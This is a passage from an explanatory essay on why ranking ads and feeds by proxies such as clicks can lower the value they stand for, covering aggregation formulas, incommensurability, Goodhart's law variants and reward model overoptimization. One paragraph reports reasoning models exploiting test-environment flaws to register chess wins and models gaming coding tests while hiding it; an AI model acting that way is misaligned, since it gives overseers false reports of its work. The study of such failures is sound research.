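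The gain in user value is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers defined value by a proxy. They assumed that a "love" reaction was worth 1 and that every other reaction was worth its correlation with "love". The misinformation result is stronger evidence, because the definition of value did not use fact-checkers' ratings. But the researchers re-ranked old data, so no user saw the new order and no publisher could respond to it.

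The method also assumes that there is a single value, the user's, and that each behaviour is a more or less reliable sign of it. It doesn't specify how to weigh the user's welfare against the company's profit. In the model, the best weights for producers differ from the best weights for users, and the difference becomes large as behaviours become noisier or harder to manipulate, so someone still has to decide whose weights to use. The deduction for poor quality in the auction between ads A and B raised the same problem, because the platform that set the price on regretted clicks also earned money from them.

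### Options that no weights can pick

Better weights do not help when a weighted sum is the wrong kind of formula. Suppose a platform can run its ads in three ways, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for profit and users' welfare. All three are undominated, meaning that no other option does better on one value without doing worse on the other. Many people would choose (4, 4) because it is the only option that does not completely sacrifice either the platform or its users.

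Let the weight on profit be w and the weight on welfare be 1 − w. The options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) then score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the first two options always scores at least 5, and (4, 4) never wins. An engineer who tries hundreds of weights will see the system jump from one extreme to the other at 0.5, and may conclude that no compromise exists.

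A compromise of (6, 6) would have won for any w between 0.4 and 0.6, because its values add up to 12, more than the total of 10 for each extreme. The values in (4, 4) add up to only 8. On a graph, that puts (4, 4) below the straight line that joins the extremes, and no choice of w gives a point there the highest weighted sum.

Other formulas can select (4, 4). Multiplying the two values gives 0, 0 and 16, taking the smaller gives 0, 0 and 4, and adding their square roots gives 3.2, 3.2 and 4. Each formula still produces a single number, but in all three a little welfare counts for more when there is hardly any, which a fixed rate of exchange rules out. A platform could also require welfare of at least 3 and then choose the most profitable option left, which is again (4, 4).

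A defender of weighted sums can reply that the platform should alternate. If it runs the first option on half the days and the second on the other half, it averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both measures. This reply works if the same readers see both kinds of day and a good day makes up for a bad one, because 5 then fairly describes how they fare.

Averaging fails when a later gain cannot repair an earlier loss. If a welfare score of 0 means that someone lost her savings to fraud, a 10 the next day does not undo it. Averaging also fails when different people get the high and low scores. If half the users always get 10 and the other half always get 0, the average is 5, a score nobody gets. Assigning these outcomes by lottery would give everyone the same prospects, which answers part of the complaint, but the losers would still get 0.

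A weighted sum also gives no reason to alternate between the extremes. When w is 0.5, both extremes and every mixture of them score 5. At any other weight, the same extreme scores higher every day. Someone who wants the average of (5, 5) has to add a separate rule that requires alternating.

### A division that separate scores cannot see

A sum of scores for separate impressions also cannot represent how the warehouse job ad is divided between men and women. Suppose both click on it 2% of the time, every click earns the same, and the platform shows the ad 1,000 times. Showing it to 500 men and 500 women brings 20 clicks, and so does showing it to 950 men and 50 women, so the two cases get the same total score. If men clicked 2.1% of the time, showing the ad only to men would bring 21 clicks, compared with 20.5 for the even split. A platform maximizing the total would then show the ad to no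 women, even though this gains only half a click over the even split.

Adding a bonus to every impression that goes to a woman does not fix the imbalance in this example, because a small bonus changes nothing and a larger one sends the ad only to women. Suppose the platform shows the ad once in the morning and once in the evening, and it ought to reach one man and one woman. The evening score must be higher for a woman if a man saw the ad in the morning, and higher for a man if a woman did, so no score that ignores the morning can meet both conditions. Real people differ in how likely they are to click, so a well-chosen bonus can bring the totals for men and women closer together, but engineers have to watch the totals and keep adjusting the bonus.

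Feed engineers have met this problem in another form. X's model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so its scores cannot reflect that a feed contains eight posts by one author. After the sum, X therefore reduces the scores of repeated authors. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and later ones less, down to a floor of 25%. A further step separates posts that resemble each other. Meta similarly tries to mix content types in Facebook's feed so that several videos do not appear in a row. Variety is a property of the whole list, just as an even division is a property of the whole delivery. Engineers could express variety once they let a post's score depend on what the feed already held.

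### Whether all values fit on one scale

The failures so far belong to particular formulas, which leaves open whether some other formula would always work. In *Representation of a Preference Ordering by a Numerical Function* (1954), Gérard Debreu set out conditions under which a single number can represent a ranking of options, with the better option always getting the higher number. The ranking must be complete, so that of any two options one is at least as good as the other. It must be transitive, so that if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c. And it must be continuous, so that if a is better than b, a small enough change to either option leaves a better than b.

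A single score is easy to construct for somebody who always prefers more of each value. Her score for any option is the number t for which she considers the balanced pair (t, t) exactly as good. If (2, 8) seems to her as good as (4, 4), it scores 4, and if (10, 0) seems only as good as (1, 1), it scores 1. Completeness means that she can make every such comparison, continuity guarantees that a matching pair exists, and transitivity guarantees that the scores rank the options as she does.

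A person who ranks options by users' welfare, and uses profit only to break ties, violates continuity. If both values can vary continuously, no single score can represent her ranking, because each level of welfare would need its own stretch of the number line, and there are more levels than non-overlapping stretches. This matters little on a computer, which works with finitely many values. If welfare and profit are whole numbers and profit runs from 0 to 99, the score 100 × welfare + profit reproduces her ranking exactly.

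The theorem starts from a finished ranking, which the designer lacks, and it does not guarantee that the number will be a weighted sum. Neth objects to the related idea that one can avoid constructing a proxy by obeying the axioms of rational preference. An AI system that obeys them maximises some function, but the function could be a terrible one. He thinks learning someone's preferences well enough to get the right function is no easier than building a proxy.

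Philosophers who doubt that values share a scale mostly reject completeness, the assumption that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither of these is true. Suppose a woman is choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist, and thinks neither is better. Then the law firm raises its offer slightly. If the careers had been equally good, the raise would make law the better choice, yet she may reasonably still think neither is better. A single score cannot represent her judgment, because if neither career scores higher, their scores are equal, and any increase to one would make it higher.

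Ruth Chang distinguishes options that lack a common unit from options that cannot be compared at all. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal, a relation she calls being on a par. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless painter. If that painter improved in small steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, it would be strange for one small step to make him impossible to compare with Mozart.

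In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that the problem arises before any comparison, because people value things in different ways. They love a friend, respect a stranger and use a tool. Someone who offers a price for a friendship, however high, has misunderstood friendship. On her view, if a platform deducts 27 cents for each regretted click, the amount may not be the only problem, because the deduction treats deceiving a person as something the seller can pay for.

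Critics have a simpler explanation of the clarinettist's hesitation, which is that she doesn't yet know which career is better. John Broome has suggested instead that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so a small raise may not be enough to make one career clearly better. A more practical objection is that people make these trade-offs constantly. For example, a city that declines to spend another million on road safety implies something about the value of a life. But the same city may imply a very different figure when it sets its fire service's budget, so its choices need not reveal a single scale.

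Raz and Debreu do not contradict each other, since Raz denies a premise that Debreu assumes. The dispute matters for an ad system because it has to show something every time. A person who considers two options on a par may pick one today and the other tomorrow without making a mistake, but a system with a fixed score makes the same pick millions of times a day. One way to leave such options unranked is to keep a range of weights and call an option better only if it scores higher under every weight in the range. With w anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the option (10, 0) scores between 3 and 7 while (4, 4) always scores 4, so neither is better. That may describe the situation accurately, but it does not determine which ad to show.

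### Scalar reward in machine learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have had a version of this argument. In that field, a program, usually called an agent, receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to maximise the total. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that maximising such a reward could be enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, from perception to language. They don't consider a single number a serious restriction, because it can represent a weighted combination of objectives, among other things.

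Vamplew and colleagues replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They doubt that one number can account for all of biological or machine intelligence, and argue for rewards that represent several objectives separately. Even where a single number produces intelligent behaviour, they consider it too risky a basis for systems meant to serve human values. Silver and colleagues address a partly different question, which is where abilities come from. A very able agent may still have the wrong trade-off built into its reward.

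An agent whose reward is a weighted sum of profit and welfare will learn to choose one of the extremes over (4, 4). Rewarding it with the product of the two values at each step makes it choose (4, 4), which brings 16 a step against 0 for either extreme. But if the designers care about the totals over two steps, this reward teaches the wrong behaviour. Alternating the extremes gives totals of 10 and 10, whose product is 100, while two rounds of (4, 4) give 8 and 8, whose product is 64. A defender of the single number can keep it by letting the agent track the totals and rewarding it at the end, but only if someone foresees the problem.

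An agent with separate objectives must still weigh them to choose an action, but keeping them separate lets people inspect and change the weighting. X's feed partly works this way, because its model makes separate predictions and a short list of weights then combines them. Designers can understand and adjust simple weights more easily than a learned measure of value, which Milli and colleagues give as a reason for the popularity of such weights.

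### Commensuration and value capture

*Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), by the sociologists Espeland and Stevens, defines commensuration as turning different qualities into a common metric. This takes work and organisation. Much of its usefulness comes from discarding information, because an official can then compare a hundred projects by one figure without knowing any of them well. It also changes who can take part in the argument. Espeland studied the Yavapai, a Native American community in Arizona whose land a proposed dam would have flooded. Government analysts could enter the land in their calculations at a price. The Yavapai said that the land was part of who they were and not for sale, but a calculation in dollars could represent that answer only as a higher price.

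Refusing to quantify a harm also has drawbacks. If a dam's effects on a community appear nowhere in the calculation, an official can treat them as zero. The loss to the job seeker who never sees the ad is also left out, and a rough number might serve her better than refusing on principle to estimate it.

*Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes how metrics can change the people who use them. People whose values are rich and subtle, or are becoming so, enter a setting that offers a simplified and usually numerical version of those values. Value capture occurs when the simple version takes over their reasoning. Someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about steps. Similarly, an engineer who joined an ad company to make advertising more useful might come to want a higher click-through rate for its own sake.

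Adopting a metric as one's own standard goes further than changing one's behaviour to meet it. European political parties complained to Facebook that a change to the ranking had forced them to be more negative, according to leaked documents that Milli and colleagues quote. They had followed the incentive, but the complaint shows that they still judged the result by other standards. A party that had adopted the metric as its own standard would have been pleased with its numbers. If the people who run a platform adopt the metric as their standard, nobody there is left to notice the gap between the metric and its purpose.

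Neth agrees with Nguyen that proxy metrics distort values, but doubts that this makes them bad on the whole. A proxy may be worth having when the full value is too complicated to measure. People also deliberately adopt simple goals. A runner training for a particular time has not necessarily forgotten why she runs, though from the outside it is hard to distinguish her from one who has. A further objection is that values change all the time, often for the better, so a change that follows a metric is not automatically a loss. Nguyen answers that the metric was made for somebody else's purposes. An institution needs a measure that works for everyone and is easy to pass between offices, and a person who adopts it gives up the chance to adjust her values to her own life.

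## Why maximising a proxy can lower the value it stands for

When a platform starts ranking ads by clicks, users may benefit at first because the ads that nobody wanted disappear. Proxy failure comes later, if further gains in clicks begin to lower the true value. Researchers have two main mathematical explanations for this. The first is that resources are limited, so improving what the proxy counts can take resources from what it leaves out. The second, a statistical explanation, is that the options with the highest scores are often those whose scores are most wrong.

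### How omitted values pay for the ones that count

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of numerical features, each measuring something people want more of. Every feature uses up some of a shared resource, such as money, attention or space on a screen, so they cannot all be high at once. Each also has a minimum. The true value depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them, because designers cannot list or measure the rest. A machine then changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can be.

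Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor in that state. Suppose the proxy has reached its maximum while an omitted feature, say the honesty of the ads, is still above its floor. Lowering honesty slightly would free some of the resource without changing the proxy, because honesty is not part of it. Using the freed resource on a feature the proxy does count would raise the proxy, so it was not at its maximum.

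The argument does not depend on the true value, so it holds however much people care about honesty. It does require every feature to use resources. If misled readers stop visiting, honesty helps to bring in clicks, and cutting it may free no resources. The model does not cover features that support each other in this way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of these four quantities at 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table shows one possible path, using invented figures and assuming that no quantity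 can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| | 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true value rises from 18 to 20 and then falls well below 18. The last step has the worst trade-off, since it raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers the true value by 1.86. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, the true value also rises, levels off and then drops, and it ends in a loss whichever two of the four features the proxy contains.

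### When the loss outweighs the gain

Maximising a proxy can push an omitted feature to its minimum without doing harm. In an example from Neth, two features, x and y, can't fall below 0, and their sum can't exceed 5. The true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Maximising the proxy gives x = 0 and y = 5, which also maximises the true value, because a unit of y takes up as much of the total as a unit of x and is worth twice as much. The theorem therefore shows harm only if a further condition holds.

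In Neth's main example, the true value is x + y, say happiness plus beauty. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x and y at least 0, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. The best state splits the resource evenly, so 2^x and 2^y are both 10, x and y are both about 3.32, and the true value is about 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, maximising it leaves y at 0. Since 2^0 is 1, this leaves 19 of the 20 for x, which reaches about 4.25, and the true value is also about 4.25.

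This is a loss of about 1.75 for someone who starts at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a gain of about 0.25 for someone who starts at (2, 2), with a total of 4. So the harm depends on the starting point as well as the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have their own condition for harm. For any given amount, the set of states that the resource limit allows, ignoring the floors, and that are worth at least that amount must be compact. A compact set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity, so moving far enough in any direction must eventually exceed the resource limit or bring the value below the given amount. They prove that the condition holds if and only if maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level, provided that an omitted feature has a low enough floor.

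The first of Neth's two objections is that real floors may not be that low. The main example meets the compactness condition, yet the person at (2, 2) gains because y cannot go below 0. If y could fall to −5, the proxy's maximum would be worth about −0.68, and the same person would lose 4.68.

The second objection is that the compactness condition excludes any true value with a lower limit. If no outcome can be worth less than 0, every state within the resource limit is worth at least 0, and those states stretch to infinity once the floors are ignored. But a proxy can still fail when the true value has a lower limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks the states in the same order. The best state and the proxy's choice do not change, so the person at (3, 3) still ends up worse off, even though compactness no longer holds.

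Minimal Balance, one of two other conditions Neth proposes, requires that every state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its floor. When this condition holds, the state that maximises the proxy is never the best one. The main example meets it, because the best state has the omitted y at 3.32. The example with x + 2y does not, because its best state has the omitted x at its floor of 0.

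Actual Balance is a stricter condition. It requires that some omitted feature is above its floor now, and that every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present state. When this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. Someone at (3, 3) meets it, because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but someone at (2, 2) does not.

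Both conditions require less of the true value than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states, in which some pairs may be unranked. Someone who agrees with Raz that some options cannot be ranked could still accept that the present is better than any state in which honesty is at its lowest possible level.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion. It states that every outcome with a certain feature at its floor is worse than today, and the theorem adds that the process ends at such an outcome. People can discuss the condition without a formula, for example by asking whether any amount of ad income could make up for users regretting every click. Most users would say no, but an owner who plans to sell the company next year might say yes, so the answer depends on whose true value is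 being considered.

Even a harmful proxy may be worth using if the true value is expensive to find. To make the comparison, Neth defines two measures of proxy loss:

ideal proxy loss = true value of the best state − true value of the state the proxy leads to

actual proxy loss = true value of the present state − true value of the state the proxy leads to

In the main example the ideal loss is about 2.40. Measuring y and maximising the true value is worthwhile if the extra work reduces value by 1, in the same units, but the proxy is the better choice if that work reduces value by 3. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, meaning a gain, from (2, 2).

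These results all concern the long run and don't establish how soon the harm arrives. On one path from (3, 3), the system first uses up the spare resource, which raises x to 3.58 and the total to 6.58 while y stays at 3. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y. The total does not drop below 6 until x passes 4, and by then the proxy has made four-fifths of its entire gain. On another path, y falls first and the total drops at once. Neth points out that predicting which path the system will take requires stronger assumptions about how it searches, and that the model also leaves out uncertainty and people who react to the system.

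### Paying for the task that someone can measure

Economists had found a similar effect in employment. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying him for the measured tasks makes him do more of them, and it also means he gives up pay for every hour he spends on the others. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to drop whatever the tests miss, such as encouraging curiosity.

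Suppose an ad salesman works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. He finds selling and checking advertisers equally tiring, so he divides his time as his employer asks, 25 hours to selling and 15 to checking. An hour of selling is worth $50 to the firm and an hour of checking $100, so his week is worth $2,750. The firm can count sales but cannot tell how carefully he checks. It introduces a commission of $10 for each hour's worth of sales. He now works 45 hours and spends them all selling. His week is worth $2,250 to the firm, or $1,800 after the commission.

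In this simple version, even a one-cent commission would have drawn the employee away from checking, because nothing else made him prefer one task to the other. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than any payment for results, even if the employer can measure one task perfectly. Measuring sales more accurately would not help this firm.

The resource here is the worker's time, and the worker takes it away from the unmeasured task for the same reason that honesty fell to its minimum in the proof. But a worker on a fixed wage still does the job, out of habit, pride or a wish to stay employed. A learning system has no equivalent of a fixed wage, because without an objective it has nothing to learn from.

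### Choosing by an imperfect measure

A proxy can also fail without competition for resources, because choosing the highest scores favours particular kinds of error. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four kinds, which often occur together.

- Regressional: a high score comes partly from the goal and partly from lucky error, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors.
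- Extremal: the highest scores lie in a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: somebody acts on the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, like a teacher who raises marks by changing them.
- Adversarial: people with other goals take advantage of the proxy, as a seller does with a misleading ad.

Two dice can illustrate the regressional kind. If a red die represents an ad's true quality and a white die represents the error in measuring it, the ad's score is their sum. Among throws that total 10, the red die averages 5. The score is 3 above its average of 7, but the quality is only 1.5 above its average of 3.5. The other 1.5 points come from lucky measurement error.

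Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a general formula for this. It applies when the goal and the error are independent and both follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. If both are centred on zero, then

expected goal = proxy score × goal variance ÷ (goal variance + error variance)

where the variance measures how widely a quantity is spread. If the two variances are equal, a score of 2 predicts a goal of 1. If the error variance is only a quarter of the goal variance, the same score predicts 1.6.

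If quality and error each have a variance of 1, a platform that picks the highest-scoring of 10 ads will get one with a score of about 2.2 and a true quality of about 1.1. If it picks from 1,000 ads, the score will be about 4.6 and the quality about 2.3. The gap between score and quality roughly doubles, but the platform still gets a better ad.

Demski and Garrabrant think this is the easiest kind of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule (the standard way to update an estimate on evidence) gives the correction. If all the scores are equally uncertain, the correction scales them down by the same factor, and the same ad still comes first. If some scores are less certain than others, the correction can change the choice. An ad with a score of 2 and an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1, while an ad with a score of 1.5 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality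 of 1.2 and is the better pick. Bayes' rule cannot recover information the measure lost, and Manheim and Garrabrant stress that every inexact measure has this effect.

Regressional error alone cannot explain proxy failure, because in the formula the expected goal always rises with the score. But the correlation between score and goal falls among high-scoring ads. With equal variances, it is 0.71 over all ads and about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores. The average quality of those top ads is 1.9, compared with 0 overall, but someone who looked only at them might decide that the score had stopped working. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the term "benign" for this case, where the correlation among the selected options tends to zero while the goal keeps increasing.

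The goal and the error can also depend on each other. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal still rises in proportion to the proxy score. Because this relationship is linear, a proxy that did harm at high scores would show that harm at ordinary scores too. A proxy can work at first and fail later only if the relationship is nonlinear.

### Where the relationship bends

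Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, one rule holds everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version of it from a limited range of cases. Suppose an ad with c clicks per thousand impressions leaves c − 0.015c² people glad, and an analyst has only seen ads with between 5 and 20 clicks. A straight line fits those ads to within one person. For an ad with 60 clicks, the line predicts that 39 people will be glad, but the true number is 6.

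In the second, the rule itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Ads may have a similar boundary. An ad can reach a certain click rate by being useful to more people, but the few ads far above that rate may have got there by another method, as the slimming pill did.

Whether a system finds the exceptions then depends on how many options it searches. Suppose one ad in 1,000 is a trick that gets more clicks than any honest ad and leaves nobody glad. For each honest ad, the number of clicks equals the number of people it leaves glad. This number is normally distributed across honest ads, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 3. The platform picks the ad with the most clicks from a random batch.

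| Ads to choose from | Chance of picking a trick | People glad if all ads are honest | People glad on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 17.5 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 21.6 | less than 0.1 |

Every row uses the same ads and the same proxy. Choosing from 100 ads is better than choosing from 10, but choosing from 1,000 is worse than picking an ad at random. An analyst who tested the proxy on 200 ads would probably see no trick ads and find that clicks matched gladness perfectly. Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change is sharp and comes only with stronger optimisation.

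### Heavy tails

The trick ads are a crude example of a heavy tail, in which very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, a value more than five standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 3.5 million cases. In a power-law distribution, the probability of large values falls much more slowly. If the chance of an error greater than x is proportional to 1/x³, doubling x makes such an error only eight times as rare.

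In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens to a goal as they select fewer and fewer options, keeping those with the highest proxy scores. They model the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, which is independent of the goal except in one worst case.

Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy has the power law above. To reach a score of 11, the best options need an error of at least 10 and the worst need one of at least 11, so the best are (11/10)³, or 1.33, times as likely to reach it. For a score of 101, the ratio is only 1.03. As the required score rises, the average goal among the selected options increases while modest errors are enough, then falls back towards the average of all the options, so very strict selection is almost no better than a random pick.

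As the cutoff rises, the correlation between goal and score among the options that pass it becomes negative. With this power law, errors above a given threshold average one and a half times that threshold. At a cutoff of 11, options with a goal of 0 need errors of at least 11, which average 16.5, so their scores also average 16.5. Options with a goal of 1 need errors of at least 10, which average 15, so their scores average 16, which is lower than the average for the worse options.

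If the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws, the exact condition depends on their two exponents. The density of the goal falls off as g^−γ and that of the discrepancy as x^−β, with γ and β both greater than 3. A larger exponent means a thinner tail.

- If γ is less than β, so that the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top scores tends to 1. The highest scores then really do come from the best options.
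- If γ is greater than β, so that the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top scores becomes negative, although it shrinks towards zero as selection becomes stricter still.

Maximising a proxy can start to lower the goal only when selection is extreme. In a case with γ = 7, β = 3.5 and a discrepancy whose standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, El-Mhamdi and Hoang see the harm only when they keep about one option in four million. Under their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.9 is safe only for picking roughly the top half, and picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too cautious for the case above and comes from examples in which the goal has an upper limit, but it shows that a correlation of 0.9 in ordinary data is weak evidence of how well the proxy tracks the goal at the extremes.

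If a proxy's errors are independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy may achieve nothing, but on average it cannot do worse than picking at random. An option that does better on the goal needs less luck to pass any threshold on the proxy, so on average the selected options are at least as good as the rest. Selection can do worse than random only if the errors are related to the goal, as they were in the table of trick ads.

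El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which maximising the proxy makes the expected goal fall without limit. The discrepancy between proxy and goal has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is slightly heavier when the goal is worse. As selection becomes stricter, terrible options make up more and more of the top scorers. An engineer who checked the mean and variance of the discrepancy at every level of the goal would not detect the problem.

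A heavier-tailed discrepancy can leave the expected goal higher, as an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi shows. In their example, the goal follows a light-tailed exponential distribution, while the discrepancy has a heavier, power-law tail and tends to be large when the goal is small. For scores above a high cutoff m, the expected goal is roughly (1/m)^(b−1), where b is larger for a thinner tail. At a cutoff of 10, this gives about 0.01 if b is 3 and about 0.001 if b is 4. A large discrepancy is rarer when the tail is thinner, so when one occurs it is stronger evidence that the goal is very low.

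A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang comes closer to a real recommender. A user has a fixed preference, but the content she has already seen shifts her current taste towards it. The designers' measure underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 simulated algorithms, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest score on the true goal was 56,539, but the algorithm that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the true goal.

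Part of this collapse comes from how El-Mhamdi and Hoang define satisfaction. Content that matches the user's taste exactly earns 100,000 points in a round, and content that misses by 0.1 earns about 100, so a small mistake about her taste produces an enormous discrepancy. They themselves say that the example isn't compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. People have to measure, for each system, whether the errors of click rates or watch time have heavy tails.

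### The experiments of 2022 and what came after

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured a full curve of this kind for language models. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model with 6 billion adjustable weights stood in for them. The researchers treated its "gold" score as the true value and used its choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, which served as proxies.

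They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system picks the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes answers with higher scores. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, the curve followed the formula

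gold score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would have written anyway. The distance d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with the number of answers. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would be 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, 1.00 for the best of 150, 0.95 for 1,000 and 0.66 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar formula, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d.

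The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold scores and reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, the proxies learned very little. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

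If independent normal errors had been the only problem, the gold score would have risen throughout. Gao and colleagues infer from its fall that the errors had some other distribution or that other kinds of Goodhart's law were involved. The experiment is limited because the gold score came from another reward model of the same family, not from people. It shows how a small model's score diverges from a large model's, but either score could diverge from human judgment in a different way. The language models were also versions of GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

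Majka and El-Mhamdi have since extended the theory to errors that depend on the goal, and other researchers have described newer models that exploit their objectives. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites tests in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to beat a chess program. When the position looked lost, they often exploited flaws in the test environment to register a win. Neth cites work from 2025 in which models found ways to score well on coding problems without solving them as intended, and hid this. These cases show that capable systems find the exceptions, where a high score does not reflect the true value, but they do not show how much optimisation it takes before that value starts to fall.

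Maier and colleagues argue that, for systems meant to satisfy human preferences, nobody can know in advance whether maximising a proxy will be harmful, because the true goal cannot be written down and the tail of the discrepancy between goal and proxy is therefore unknown. They add that harm is a plausible default, since a proxy leaves so much unconstrained that the discrepancy can grow in many directions. The first claim is better supported. Not knowing the tail does not make a heavy one likely, and normally distributed errors are benign even when their tails are no thinner than the goal's.

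Gao and colleagues could draw the falling half of the curve because they had chosen the true value and could look it up for every answer. An ad platform can measure its proxy for every impression but knows the true value for almost none, so if it finds out that it has passed the peak, it will probably do so later, from surveys and complaints.

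## Clicks and profit: what advertisers and platforms lose

Clicks ought to serve profit better than they serve anything else people want from advertising. Advertisers buy clicks to sell things, and platforms make their money from advertisers. Effects on profit are also easier to test than effects on most other values, because a company can stop showing ads to some people and see whether they buy less.

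### When a click predicts a sale without causing it

A woman who has already decided to buy running shoes from a particular shop types its name into a search engine, clicks the ad at the top of the page and buys a pair. Without the ad, she would have clicked the unpaid link. Her click predicts the purchase very well, but her earlier decision led to both. In this causal variant of Goodhart's law, buying more clicks like hers raises the proxy but not sales, because the clicks don't cause the sales.

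Suppose the shop pays $1 each for 100 clicks, 10 of the clickers buy, and each sale brings in $20 before the cost of the ad. On paper, the ad earned $200 for $100. If 8 of the 10 would have bought anyway, the ad caused two sales worth $40, and the shop lost $60. A better prediction of who clicks or who buys would not reveal the loss, since 10% of clickers buy in either case. The shop needs to know what similar people do when they see no ad:

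effect of the ad = chance of buying with the ad − chance of buying without it

The industry calls the extra purchases incremental.

Trying to get more clicks can also break the correlation. If the shop adds a flashing banner that promises a prize and gets 200 clicks, the extra visitors may want only the prize. The shop then still has 10 buyers but pays $200 to reach them.

### Clicks, site visits and purchases in 58 campaigns

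In *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues asked whether people who click on ads at least resemble people who buy. Three of the four authors worked at m6d, a firm that targets ads for brands, and the fourth was affiliated with it. They used 58 of the firm's 2011 campaigns, for well-known brands in industries from airlines to shoes.

In each campaign, they showed ads to about 5,000 randomly chosen browsers a day for one to five months, alongside the firm's usual targeting of likely customers. They left out browsers with any recorded interest in the brand. For the rest, they noted who clicked, who visited chosen pages on the brand's site, and who bought something within seven days.

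They then trained three models for each campaign, one to predict clicks, one site visits and one purchases, and tested how well each ranked buyers above non-buyers. One measure was the chance that a model ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer, which is 0.5 for guessing. The models trained on purchases averaged 0.53, while those trained on clicks averaged 0.49, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

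Another measure, lift, compares the number of buyers among the 20% of browsers a model ranks highest with the number expected by chance. The table gives averages for models that used all the available information about each browser. The last column multiplies the lift by 20%.

| Model trained on | Lift | Share of buyers in the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.91 | 18% |
| Purchases | 1.21 | 24% |
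| Site visits | 1.61 | 32% |

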